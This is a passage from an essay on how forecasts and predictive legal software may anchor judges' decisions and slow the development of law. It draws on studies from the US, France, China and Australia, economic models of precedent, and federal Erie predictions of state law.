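A number can affect a judge's decision even if it has no legal bearing on the case. The simplest way is anchoring, in which a figure pulls people's estimates towards it. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked American federal magistrate judges how much they would award the victim of a serious road accident. Some judges first had to rule on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was hopeless because the injuries were so severe, but the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the others' average of $1,249,000.

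A forecast of damages deserves more attention than that motion did, so it could easily have a similar effect. The result applies less directly to a forecast such as a 70% chance of dismissal, because the judge is then choosing between two outcomes, not adjusting a sum.

A judge may also defer to a forecast to save time. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the defendant usually hasn't responded. The court's lawyers have to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that they spend an average of four minutes doing so. The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes. Spending that long on every request would add about 5,000 hours of work a year, so the court could be tempted to rely on a forecast that it will grant a request instead of checking the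 requirements.

A forecast of a court's ruling would be a poor guide to how the court should rule. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to enforce. About half the cases were in the sample only because a debt buyer had requested a default judgment, and the court had granted all of those requests. Software trained on the court's decisions would therefore have forecast "granted" almost every time, and its forecasts would have been accurate even in cases where the court should have refused.

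The researchers built a different kind of tool, which checks each legal requirement against the documents and shows the reviewer the passages it relied on. They tested it against new labels from trained law students, three for each case, because the court's past decisions might reflect its lack of time. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the tool. They were 6.0% more accurate, averaged across requirements, and 25.9% faster with the tool. The students had more time than court staff do, so the study can't show how often a hurried reviewer would accept the tool's mistakes.

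Public opinion may do little to discourage judges from deferring to algorithms. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human, but the gap disappeared if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. Courts may therefore gain little extra public acceptance by making judges check the software's output carefully.

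Judges may also follow a forecast because departing from it means extra work or criticism. A judge who disagrees with the software may have to explain why to the losing side or to an appeal court, but she doesn't have to mention it if she agrees. If she must give reasons for any award more than 20% above or below the forecast, she might set one 19% away to avoid having to give them. Researchers could test for this by checking whether awards cluster just inside the limit.

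Finally, a judge may deliberately resist the forecast. If she ignores it, its weight in the court model is zero. The weight is negative only if she moves away from the forecast, for example by awarding more than she otherwise would to prove that the software doesn't control her. A court may include judges who ignore forecasts, resist them or defer to them, so the average weight could be near zero even if forecasts have large effects on individual cases.

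### What trials of reoffending scores add

The largest body of research on judges and algorithms concerns forecasts of defendants' behavior rather than judges' rulings. Many American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of these scores and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them. The review was not systematic and relies mostly on American studies.

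These results bear on whether judges follow numbers, but errors are easier to detect in a reoffending score than in a forecast of a judge's own ruling. A reoffending score predicts what the defendant will do, so if a judge releases someone with a high score and he commits no crime, she has some evidence that the score was too high. She has no such outside check on a forecast of her own ruling, because following a wrong forecast makes it look right.

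Judges also have more obvious grounds for departing from a reoffending score than from a forecast of their own ruling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may weigh aims such as deterrence or punishment, which the score doesn't measure. A forecast of the ruling is supposed to reflect those aims already, because the model learned from rulings in which earlier judges weighed them. That could make the forecast harder to set aside.

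In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers compared a single judge's bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. The judge rejected the recommendation in 30% of cases, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). That figure alone doesn't show how much the algorithm influenced her. If she would have made the recommended decision in 65% of cases anyway, the algorithm raised agreement by only five percentage points, to 70%.

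A judge's response may also depend on how often she sees the software's output. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes several models of this. In one, judges follow recommendations more when they receive them in a larger share of cases. In another, judges follow recommendations less after seeing more errors. If the first model is right, a trial that shows forecasts in half of a judge's cases would underestimate their influence once she sees them in all of her cases. Under the second model, judges may come to trust forecasts of their own rulings without good reason, because a judge who follows a wrong forecast makes it come true and so doesn't see the error.

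A much larger trial in Pakistan shows that experiments with working judges are feasible. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. The assistant helped with research and drafting but did not forecast rulings. In a district with the median share of judges who had the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The same design could test forecasts, but a drop in appeals could then result from better rulings or from parties seeing the same forecast and thinking an appeal was hopeless.

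### Compensation scales in French courts

French courts have long used a simpler tool, the *barème*, a scale that gives a sum or a range based on a few facts about the case. *Les barèmes, outils d'aide à la décision* (Bourreau-Dubois, Deffains and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 219 such decision aids in French courts. Some bind the judge, some apply unless she gives reasons for departing from them, and others are only suggestions.

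Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues also distinguish between scales constructed from policy choices and scales that statistically reproduce past decisions. The second kind is close to a forecast of the ruling. Myriam Doriat-Duban, one of the economists on the team, prefers constructed scales. In her contribution to Mission de recherche Droit et Justice's *Barémisation de la justice* (2022), she argues that lawmakers can choose and defend the values in a constructed scale, while prediction software may reproduce the subjectivity of past judges.

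Since 2010 the French Ministry of Justice has offered judges an optional table for child support. Sayn, Jeandidier and Bourreau-Dubois, in *La fixation du montant des pensions alimentaires*, found that its mean and median payments are close to those that appeal judges set, so the table, though meant as guidance, also roughly describes their rulings. But the differences depend on income, and the table favours 69% of the paying parents with the lowest incomes. If judges adopted it, many parents would pay a different amount, even though the average would hardly change.

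*La barémisation de la justice* (Bourreau-Dubois, Deffains and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the table on trainees at the French national school for judges. Two groups set child support in 48 simplified cases, and only one group could consult the table. The cases covered every combination of one or two children, two visiting arrangements, three pairs of parental incomes and four pairs of parental proposals.

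Trainees with the table disagreed less with one another on average, but more in some cases, especially when the father earned more than the mother. The researchers found one explanation in cases where the table's figure was higher than the mother's request. French civil procedure requires a judge to stay within what the parties ask for, so the table gave trainees a second, conflicting standard. Some obeyed the rule, while others moved towards the table's figure. The researchers warn that the trainees' inexperience may have exaggerated the effect, since many of them went outside the parents' proposals.

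Real decisions in the Paris labour court suggest that an optional scale can draw awards towards it. The scale, for unfair dismissal, applied from November 2016 to October 2017, after public debate that began in 2015. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues examined judgments from each February between 2013 and 2017 and found that a growing share of awards fell within the scale's range. The trend is only suggestive because the study covered one court and had no comparison court without the scale.

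A government order of 22 September 2017 then introduced a binding scale. The researchers applied it to about 400 earlier awards and found that 60% were above its maximum, 10% were below its minimum and about 30% were within its limits. The scale was a deliberate change of policy and would have been badly wrong as a forecast. Some labour courts resisted it. In December 2018, for example, the labour court in Troyes refused to apply the cap, arguing that it breached international agreements. In May 2022 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that judges must apply it.

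Resistance can also be less visible. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues suggest that labour judges who can't exceed the cap may award more under other headings, such as unpaid notice or holiday. In the United States, a 2001 study by Ahmed Taha found that guilty pleas became more common after federal sentencing guidelines took effect, apparently because prosecutors reduced the charges to place defendants lower on the scale. Because the resulting sentences complied with the guidelines, a predictor trained only on final charges and sentences would find strict compliance and miss the lawyers' workaround.

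Doriat-Duban suggests that some judges cooperate with a scale to avoid a stricter reform later, and that others gradually come to accept a scale they disliked at first. American research that she cites found that guidelines raised criminal sentences, as lawmakers intended, and that sentences remained high even after the guidelines became less binding. The studies don't show which motive was responsible, but they suggest that making a tool optional may not undo its influence on judges who have used it for years.

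### The French trial of predictive software

In 2017 judges at two French appeal courts tested commercial software that analysed past civil rulings. The press reported the test as a failure. In *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) studied one of the courts. They interviewed four judges, about half of those taking part, and interviewed the developer's project leader twice.

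All four judges tried the software and then lost interest. They complained that it returned too many irrelevant results and didn't let them search by the criteria they wanted. One participant had greeted the project leader at the first meeting by saying that the nightmare had arrived. But most of the judges Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed had joined out of curiosity, and their main objection was that the tool didn't work well enough.

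Several judges did use the tool to compare their own decisions with the average. The project leader recalled a judge nudging a colleague and telling him she had always said he was below average. All the judges interviewed recognised that such comparisons made them answerable to one another and to outsiders for their decisions. A judge who finds that she awards less than average may discover a mistake, but she may also raise her awards just to avoid standing out. If many judges do the same, awards move towards the average even where the facts justify a difference.

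The courts that received the software also already had tools of their own. Judges in the employment division used a spreadsheet that calculated compensation from a worker's age and length of service. Some didn't want lawyers to see it, because it might suggest that the court had already decided. Other judges used a national reference for injury claims that judges had developed. One judge recalled that around 2008 to 2010 some court presidents had opposed publishing it. They feared that it would constrain judges and that people would criticise them for not applying it. The courts eventually published it, mainly to encourage settlements.

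Several interviewees worried about the "lazy judge" who relies too heavily on such tools. One thought that judges in smaller courts, who handle many kinds of case, might find it harder to resist a statistical average than specialist appeal judges. Settlements could reduce the pressure to follow the average by resolving routine cases and leaving judges with unusual ones, where the software is less useful. Licoppe and Dumoulin are cautious about this argument because people also made it for earlier reforms of criminal procedure, which ended up putting more pressure on judges and prosecutors to work faster.

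The study can't measure the effect on rulings because it relies on four interviews after a three-month trial. The judges' complaints are also about a search tool from 2017, and current language models are much better at finding relevant cases. More accurate software wouldn't remove the worry about being blamed for departing from an average, and might increase it.

### Similar cases and warnings in China

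China has gone further by requiring judges to search for similar and related cases before they rule, so that similar cases receive similar judgments. According to China Justice Observer, the Supreme People's Court set this requirement in an opinion, and in July 2020 it specified when a search is compulsory, for instance when the law gives no clear rule or when a case goes to a court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges. Judges must generally follow the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases", while most other similar cases serve only as a reference. Many courts have software that automatically finds similar cases and shows them to the judge.

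Unlike a percentage, a list of similar cases lets a judge read the earlier decisions and see why each court ruled as it did and whether her case is different. But the choice of cases matters, because if nine of the ten cases the software shows her ended in dismissal, it has in effect forecast a 90% chance of dismissal.

Earlier cases can influence Chinese judges even when their judgments don't mention those cases. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling, and in surveys most had said that precedent played at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, tested this by giving judges a realistic case file together with statutes and earlier decisions. The precedents appeared to influence the judges' decisions significantly. The judges usually read the precedents before the statutes and spent more time on them,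 but rarely mentioned them in their written reasons. Researchers who look for the influence of similar-case software only in published judgments could therefore miss most of it.

Some Chinese courts also use software that warns a judge when her draft judgment departs too far from past ones, as Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues describe in *Automating Fairness?* (2021). Suppose past sentences for an offence average 24 months and the system warns the judge about anything above 30. A judge who thinks 36 months is right can ignore the warning, but if her superiors see it too, she may decide that the extra six months aren't worth an argument. Her 30-month sentence then enters the record as an ordinary one. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court said in an opinion that AI may only assist judges and that its results are for reference. This leaves the decision formally with the judge but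 doesn't remove the pressure to heed a warning.

The clearest figures come from prosecutors in Shanghai, who use AI to help recommend sentences. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports that judges accepted 75.8% of recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time. The difference in acceptance could mean that the software predicts judges' decisions better than prosecutors do, or that judges defer to recommendations made with software. Prosecutors might also use the software more often in simple cases, where judges would have agreed anyway. The acceptance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers' fieldwork suggests anchoring among the prosecutors, who found it very difficult to move away from the software's figure once they had seen it.

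### When past sentences became a limit

An Australian case shows how a court can treat its own past decisions as a constraint, even without software. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Dalgliesh (a pseudonym)* (2017), a man in Victoria had pleaded guilty to incest against his partner's daughter, an offence with a maximum sentence of 25 years. The trial judge sentenced him to three and a half years for that offence. The prosecution appealed, arguing that the sentence was far too low.

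Victoria's Court of Appeal thought that the usual sentences for this offence did not reflect how serious it was. But it dismissed the appeal because the sentence under appeal, though very lenient, was within the range that past cases had established.

Australia's highest court, the High Court, unanimously reversed that decision. Victoria's Sentencing Act 1991 requires judges to consider current sentencing practices along with other factors, including the maximum penalty and the seriousness of the offence. The Court of Appeal had let current sentencing practices decide the case. The High Court sent the case back for a new decision on the sentence.

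The man had a reasonable argument that the change was unfair to him, because he had pleaded guilty when sentences were low and a lawyer would have advised him accordingly. The High Court answered that an offender can expect only a just sentence according to law. On this view, a forecast based on past sentences may be excellent advice for a defendant without giving him a right to the predicted sentence, which is the difference between Holmes's adviser and Hart's judge.

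The High Court had already drawn a similar distinction in *Hili v The Queen* (2010), explaining that past sentences show what range courts have used but not that the range is correct. A predictor trained on Victoria's earlier sentences could have forecast the three and a half years quite accurately, but those sentences alone could not have shown that they were too low. The correction came because the prosecution appealed and judges compared the sentences with the statute and the harm done.

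Past sentences remain relevant after the decision. A judge who ignored them would treat similar offenders differently for no good reason, and the Sentencing Act requires her to consider them. But a busy judge may find it hard to consider a number without giving it too much weight. She could reduce the risk by writing down a provisional sentence before looking at the statistics, then asking whether any difference has a good explanation.

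### France's ban on profiling judges

The software in the 2017 French trial could sort rulings by judge. Using it to compare named judges is now a crime under France's 2019 ban on profiling judges by name. The ban also protects court clerks, and it applies even if profiling is an effect of reusing the names rather than the purpose. It doesn't cover outcome prediction in general, so a company can still forecast how a type of claim will fare in a particular court. Published rulings generally still include judges' names, but the court must remove them if disclosure would threaten the safety or privacy of the judges or people close to them.

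France's Constitutional Council approved the ban on 21 March 2019. It said Parliament wanted to stop people from using rulings to profile judges, which could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing courts strategically. The Council also rejected the argument that the ban violated the right to a fair procedure or discriminated unjustifiably between litigants.

The first reason fits what judges said in the 2017 trial about comparing themselves with an average. A judge who knows she is publicly ranked as the most generous in the region may become less generous, whether or not her awards were right. The concern about choosing courts is also reasonable. If claimants avoid a judge, she will hear a different mix of cases, and her record will then reflect the forecasts as well as her views.

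Critics reply that the ban also protects judges from legitimate scrutiny. In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a French lawyer and programmer, published an analysis that found administrative judges differed widely in how often they rejected challenges to deportation orders. Differences in the cases might explain some of the gap, but researchers can't investigate whether the judge made the difference unless they can identify each judge's rulings, by name or otherwise. In *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen warned that the ban threatens academic research and public debate about the courts. The law makes no express exception for researchers.

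The ban may also favour lawyers who appear before the same judges every week. They learn each judge's habits from experience and can advise clients accordingly, while a lawyer from another city can't buy software that would supply the same information.

France's ban may make forecasts only slightly less accurate. In the American civil cases that Lera and colleagues studied, the identity of the judge added little to a forecast once the software had the results of similar cases. If French courts are similar, predictors keep most of their influence under the ban, since judges and litigants can still see a forecast for the court as a whole. The ban does more to limit the study of differences between judges, which is one of the few ways to find out whether a court's average hides a mistake.

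## Whether the law changes more slowly

A court can correct a mistake in its own rulings only when someone brings it a case that raises the same point. Judges in the United States and England made much of the law this way, one dispute at a time, and lawyers call the result common law. If forecasts change which disputes reach judges, they could also change how the law develops. The argument runs as follows:

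1. Courts change the law only in disputes that people bring to them and don't settle.
2. A dispute that could change the law usually resembles earlier cases that lost, so a predictor trained on those cases gives it a low chance.
3. People who trust the forecasts drop such disputes or settle them cheaply.
4. Courts therefore get fewer chances to change the law, and it adapts more slowly.

Forecasts based on a past pattern of rulings could entrench that pattern by discouraging or influencing the cases that might change it.

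In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2021) warned that prediction could take away the law's capacity to adapt. Alexander quotes them in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* and adds that heavy reliance on forecasts could produce "a sort of super stare decisis". Stare decisis is the principle that courts follow precedent. Courts can normally depart from a precedent or limit it, but they can't do so if lawyers bring only the kinds of claim that have already won.

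One of her examples is sexual harassment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the American law against sex discrimination at work, doesn't mention harassment. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that harassment is a form of discrimination, and courts eventually agreed. Several of the first claims lost in trial courts in the 1970s, so a predictor trained on those rulings would have discouraged later claims.

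Most changes in the law are much smaller. Stiglitz thinks courts learn mainly by distinguishing earlier decisions, which means finding that an old rule doesn't cover the new facts. Outsiders rarely notice these rulings, and they would be even less likely to notice if such cases stopped reaching court. Judges may also see forecasts for the cases that do reach them. Stiglitz cites Chief Justice John Roberts, who said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

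### Brown v. Board of Education

Stiglitz tests the argument on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools violate the Constitution. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court had allowed segregation on the theory that separate facilities could be equal. In the years before *Brown*, the Court became stricter about equality but declined to reconsider *Plessy*. Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign against segregated schools, doubted that a majority would overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast that the challengers would lose.

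He is probably right, though it depends on how the model used earlier cases. Black students had won several Supreme Court cases about graduate and law schools since 1938, including two in 1950, because the states had offered them nothing equal. Software that only counted wins might have given the families in *Brown* a good chance. But in the Topeka lawsuit that gave *Brown* its name, the trial court had found the black and white schools substantially equal, so the families needed the Court to abandon *Plessy*'s rule for schools. A model that accounted for this difference would have given them a low chance. It would also have had no votes by Chief Justice Earl Warren to learn from, because he joined the Court between the first and second arguments in the case.

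The families went ahead and won unanimously. Their lawyers came from the legal arm of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that wanted to end segregation, so they had reasons to sue that a lawyer working for a share of the damages would not have. *Brown* therefore shows that some important cases go ahead despite an unfavourable forecast, but not how many are dropped because of one.

Pessimism affected the timing of the NAACP's campaign against school segregation. Its lawyers spent years on graduate schools, where they could win under *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and didn't attack segregation directly until 1950. That may have been wise, because a challenge that reaches a top court too early can strengthen the rule it attacks. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy by five votes to four, and it didn't overrule that decision until 2003. Lawyers who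 wait because of an accurate forecast might sometimes change the law sooner.

### How much slower

Stiglitz expects learning to slow down but not stop, because some people will bring cases regardless of the forecast. How much it slows depends on how many such people there are. For example, if each challenge to an outdated rule has a 5% chance of persuading the courts to change it, the change will take 20 challenges on average.

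| Challenges a year | Average wait for a change | Chance the rule survives ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | under 1% |
| 5 | 4 years | 8% |
| 1 | 20 years | 60% |
| 0 | no change | 100% |

Going from ten challenges to five adds only two years to the wait, but going from five to one adds sixteen. A few lawyers who ignore forecasts can therefore shorten the wait considerably in a field that everyone else has abandoned.

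The effect also depends on which challenges disappear. Suppose one of the ten has a 30% chance of changing the rule and the other nine have 2% each. Together they have a 42% chance of changing it within the year. If forecasts remove the nine weak challenges, the chance falls only to 30%, and the courts save a lot of work. If forecasts remove the strong one, it falls to 17%. A predictor trained only on rulings under the old rule may not distinguish the strong challenge from the weak ones, because all ten resemble cases that lost.

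Engstrom and Gelbach expect legal software to advance fastest where data are plentiful, disputes are repetitive, rules are stable, and some party goes to court often enough to profit from the investment. Entrenchment would do little harm in such a field at first, since few of its rules need changing. It could do harm later if conditions change after people have come to rely on the forecasts.

Stiglitz points out that more settlement almost unavoidably slows learning, but prediction also helps people tell what the law requires, so they can obey it and stay out of court. He concludes that the best amount of predictability lies between none and total, but he doesn't estimate where.

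### Why old precedents normally get replaced

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, offer a reason to think that the law will correct itself. They treat the precedents in a field as a stock of capital, like a factory's machines:

$$L_t = I_{t-1} + (1-\delta)L_{t-1}$$

Here $L_t$ is the stock of useful precedent in year $t$, $I_{t-1}$ is what new rulings added the year before, and $\delta$ is the share of its value that the stock loses each year as conditions change. For instance, a ruling about a collision between horse-drawn wagons became less useful once people drove cars.

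As precedents lose value, people find it harder to predict what a court will do. The two sides then disagree more often about the likely outcome, so fewer disputes settle and judges issue more rulings. The parties usually care only about winning, but their cases also produce new precedents. Once there are enough of these, results become easier to predict and litigation falls again. In this account, courts don't need to plan how to keep the law up to date, because people litigate more when the law is uncertain, and those cases update it.

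Courts replace their precedents quickly. Landes and Posner sampled 658 decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1974 and 1975. Half of the citations to the Supreme Court were to decisions less than 9.8 years old, and half of the citations to other courts were to decisions less than 4.3 years old. In civil rights, where statutes and social attitudes were changing, the appeals courts' output of precedents had grown by 15.6% a year since 1953, more than three times the average across all subjects.

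*The Citation and Depreciation of US Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs 2013) found that citations to a Supreme Court decision fall by about 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the appeals courts between its first and twentieth years, or roughly 8% to 10% a year. But citations are an imperfect measure of legal change, since a court may cite a recent case that only repeats an old rule. Citations also don't show that uncertainty brought the new cases to court.

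### When both sides trust the same old forecast

Landes and Posner's correction depends on the two sides disagreeing about the claimant's chance of winning. Suppose delivery companies switch to electric vans, which cyclists can't easily hear, and judges gradually become more willing to hold the companies responsible. Claims like the cyclist's used to succeed 30% of the time and would now succeed 60% of the time. With the same stakes and trial costs as before, the two sides settle unless her estimate of her chance of winning is more than 20 points above the company's.

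If her lawyer has noticed the change and the company's lawyer hasn't, they estimate her chance of winning at 60% and 30% respectively. They go to trial, and the ruling helps to update the law. If both lawyers rely on software trained on the older rulings, both estimate 30% and they settle for about $30,000. The old precedents are much less useful now, but neither side feels uncertain, so they don't go to trial.

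A range would be more useful than a less confident forecast, because both sides might accept 50% as readily as 30%. If the software put her chance of winning between 20% and 60%, she might hope for 60% while the company hoped for 20%, and they would be far enough apart to go to trial. The parties would pay for that trial, though other people would get most of the benefit of the new ruling.

The correction should work best after a change that everyone can see. When a legislature passes a new statute, both sides know that the old rulings are a poor guide, and their lawyers will often read the new text differently. The correction should also work better when the parties use different predictors trained on different records. It is weakest after a gradual change that nobody announces, such as the shift in judges' attitudes to electric vans.

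Some disputes would still go to trial even if everyone shared one forecast of how courts apply the law, because people would disagree about what happened. The cyclist and the driver may give different accounts of who had the green light. But Landes and Posner point out that a trial over facts alone adds little to the stock of precedent. If software settles mainly the legal disagreements, the number of new precedents could fall faster than the number of trials.

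### Whether bad rules still attract lawsuits

In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued that inefficient rules produce more litigation than efficient ones. An inefficient rule costs people more than it saves them, for example by making cyclists pay for accidents that delivery companies could have prevented more cheaply. If such rules come before judges more often, they get replaced more often, even if no judge is trying to make the law efficient. This is the opposite of entrenchment, in which the rules that most need to change stay out of court.

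Priest reasoned that bad rules raise the amount at stake, and that larger disputes are less likely to settle. Suppose the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 10 percentage points, and a trial costs $20,000 in total. A $100,000 claim settles because 10% of it is $10,000, which is less than the cost of a trial, but a $300,000 claim goes to trial because 10% of it is $30,000. If both sides accept the same forecast, their estimates don't differ, and even a very large claim settles. A shared forecast can therefore stop bad rules from going to trial more often than good ones.

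Rubin's mechanism is harder to remove, because it depends on parties who care about future cases. A delivery company that expects hundreds of similar claims would benefit from a better rule in all of them, so it may refuse to settle even when both sides agree on the odds. If both put the chance of a new rule at 10%, a trial that costs $20,000 is worthwhile if the new rule would save the company more than $200,000 later. A forecast of 2% would raise the required saving to $1 million, which would discourage some companies but not the largest.

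The cyclist has no such reason to continue, because she doesn't expect another accident. Landes and Posner note that most litigants, like her, gain nothing from the precedent they create. Rubin recognised that when only one side has an interest in future cases, the law tends to move in that side's favour, whether or not the result is efficient. Widespread forecasting could make this worse, affecting the law's direction as well as its speed, because ordinary claimants would bring fewer test cases while insurers, large companies and government agencies would still find some of theirs worth the cost.

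It's also unclear how much improvement forecasts would delay. Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Overruling and the Instability of Law* models appeal judges who replace rules to suit their own preferences. In the model, overruling makes the law unstable and rarely makes it efficient, regardless of which disputes are litigated. If real courts behave that way, fewer opportunities to overrule would mean more stability and little loss of efficiency. This means slower change isn't always bad, though it wouldn't justify keeping a rule as harmful as *Plessy*'s.

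### A field of law that lost its cases

Online consumer contracts show how the law can develop when state courts decide fewer disputes. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler (2020) report in *The Hollowed Out Common Law* that state courts issued fewer rulings on these contracts, although contract law is mostly state law. The law settled on one or a few influential decisions, a pattern they call a "tournament effect". These decisions usually came from federal appeals courts, and later courts, including states' highest courts, followed them even when the original case had arisen under another state's law.

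Prediction software didn't cause this. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler conjecture that many consumer contracts kept disputes out of court by requiring private arbitration and forbidding customers to combine their claims. Arbitrators settle disputes without creating precedents. Landes and Posner noted this in 1976 and suggested that it might justify public subsidies for the courts.

The example supports the first part of the entrenchment argument, because courts in this field had fewer state rulings to draw on. But it also shows that judges can produce a settled rule from very few cases. The main loss was variety, since state courts that might have tried different rules adopted the same one. A predictor trained on the later rulings would forecast the next result with confidence because many courts agreed, although most of them had followed a single opinion.

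Arbitration also makes the effect of forecasting difficult to measure. A researcher could compare fields with heavy use of predictors to other fields, and check whether their courts begin to cite older cases or distinguish and overrule precedents less often. But companies that can afford good forecasts often write arbitration clauses too, and forecasts and arbitration would both reduce the number of rulings. Alexander and Stiglitz describe entrenchment as a risk, but neither measures it.

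### Legislation and regulation

A legislature can change a rule without waiting for a lawsuit, and a government agency can often do the same by issuing a regulation. If delivery companies' electric vans made cycling more dangerous, a transport ministry could require the vans to emit a warning sound, whatever courts had ruled in the past. Entrenchment should therefore matter less in fields where lawmakers revise the rules regularly, such as tax.

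New statutes also contribute to the process that Landes and Posner describe. They make precedents based on the old wording obsolete, and because most statutes are general or ambiguous, people go to court over what the new ones mean. Courts still have to supply much of the detail, so legislation can't fully replace litigation.

Legislatures don't always act either. Congress passed no civil rights law between 1875 and 1957, so the families in *Brown* had little hope of help from it. An ordinary statute also can't override the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. Statutes can become outdated too, and Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in 1982 that courts should therefore be able to update old ones.

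Lawmakers also learn from lawsuits, including those that fail. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had waited too long to sue over unequal pay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that Congress could correct the result, and in January 2009 Congress changed the time limit. If lawyers turn away claims that software predicts will fail, legislatures will hear about fewer problems of this kind.

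### Whether courts should make themselves less predictable

Stiglitz proposes that courts manage predictability by controlling the information they release. His least disruptive proposal is to change when appeals courts name the judges who will hear a case. The D.C. Circuit names them early, the Eighth Circuit about a month before argument, many other courts one or two weeks before, and some only that morning. A court that thought too many appeals were settling could name the judges later, and its administrators could make the change without changing how judges work.

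Announcing an appeals panel later would probably have little effect on entrenchment. By the time a case reaches an appeals court, a lawyer has accepted it and a lower court has usually ruled, so a later announcement doesn't help claims that lawyers refused or that settled early. When Lera and colleagues tested forecasts of ordinary civil cases, judges' identities added little. Identities matter more in the US Supreme Court, but all the justices normally hear every case there, so there is no panel to conceal.

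A second proposal is for courts to issue more unsigned opinions. When each judge writes separately, as judges did in the early Supreme Court, software can learn how each one reasons. An unsigned opinion for the whole court reveals much less about individual judges. Stiglitz argues that an unsigned opinion can still give full reasons. But he accepts that hiding authorship could change the decisions themselves, as some courts intend when they speak as an institution. It would also make individual judges harder to hold to account, and software might still recognise some of them by their writing style.

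Courts could go further and stop publishing dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court publish none, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published none until 1971. Withholding dissents would remove individual votes from the training data, and Stiglitz considers those votes perhaps the most important predictor. He calls this a dramatic step for a country like the United States.

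If judges published fewer dissents, predictors would have less information about them, but the law could also change more slowly. Lawyers can learn from a published dissent that at least one judge would have ruled the other way, and they can use its argument in the next case. Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only justice to dissent in *Plessy*. For the next 58 years, opponents of segregation could draw on his opinion that the Constitution is "color-blind". Without such opinions, lawyers would have less reason to challenge a rule that the court appeared to support unanimously.

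## Existing legal tests that depend on past or predicted rulings

American law had rules that depend on past or expected rulings long before prediction software existed. Courts have applied some of them for decades, and their decisions show how such a rule can preserve a mistake and who eventually corrects it.

### Federal courts that predict state law

Suppose the cyclist lives in New Jersey and the delivery company is based in Pennsylvania. Because they come from different states and her claim exceeds $75,000, a federal court can hear it. Since *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), federal judges have had to decide such cases under state law. If the state's highest court hasn't settled the question, the judge must predict how that court would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an "Erie guess".

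Clerkin (2021) collects cases in which federal judges could decline to follow a state high court decision that seemed to settle the point, because they believed the state court would now depart from it.

The judge is forecasting what other judges would do, so she avoids the circularity that Hart described. But her forecast decides a real case, and the losing party cannot appeal from a federal court to a state court. If a federal appeals court makes the prediction, the trial judges below that court normally follow it until the state's courts or legislature show that it was wrong. In the meantime, litigants can rely on the prediction, and the side it favours has a reason to prefer federal court. The state's highest court may then hear fewer of the cases that would let it correct a wrong prediction.

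In a 1992 article, Dolores Sloviter, then chief judge of the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey), listed several wrong predictions about state law by federal judges in her circuit. They had predicted that unmarried partners could claim damages for losing a partner's companionship, and that the time limit for suing over a death could start late if the family had no way of discovering the cause. State courts decided otherwise on both points. *Examining the Power of Federal Courts to Certify Questions of State Law*, which cites her article, describes federal rulings on unsettled state law as "educated guesses" at best.

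Gerda DeWeerth lost her claim to a Monet because a federal court wrongly predicted New York law. The painting disappeared from her family's possession in Germany in 1945, and in the early 1980s she traced it to a collector in New York, Edith Baldinger. In 1987 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, predicted that the state's highest court would require owners to search diligently for stolen art, and ruled against DeWeerth because she hadn't searched hard enough. The judges chose not to ask the state court because they doubted the question would come up often. It came up within four years, in a suit by the Guggenheim Museum over a missing Chagall, and the state court rejected the Second Circuit's prediction. DeWeerth asked the federal courts to reopen her case, but in 1994 the Second Circuit refused because it thought the finality of its judgment mattered more than correcting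 the error.

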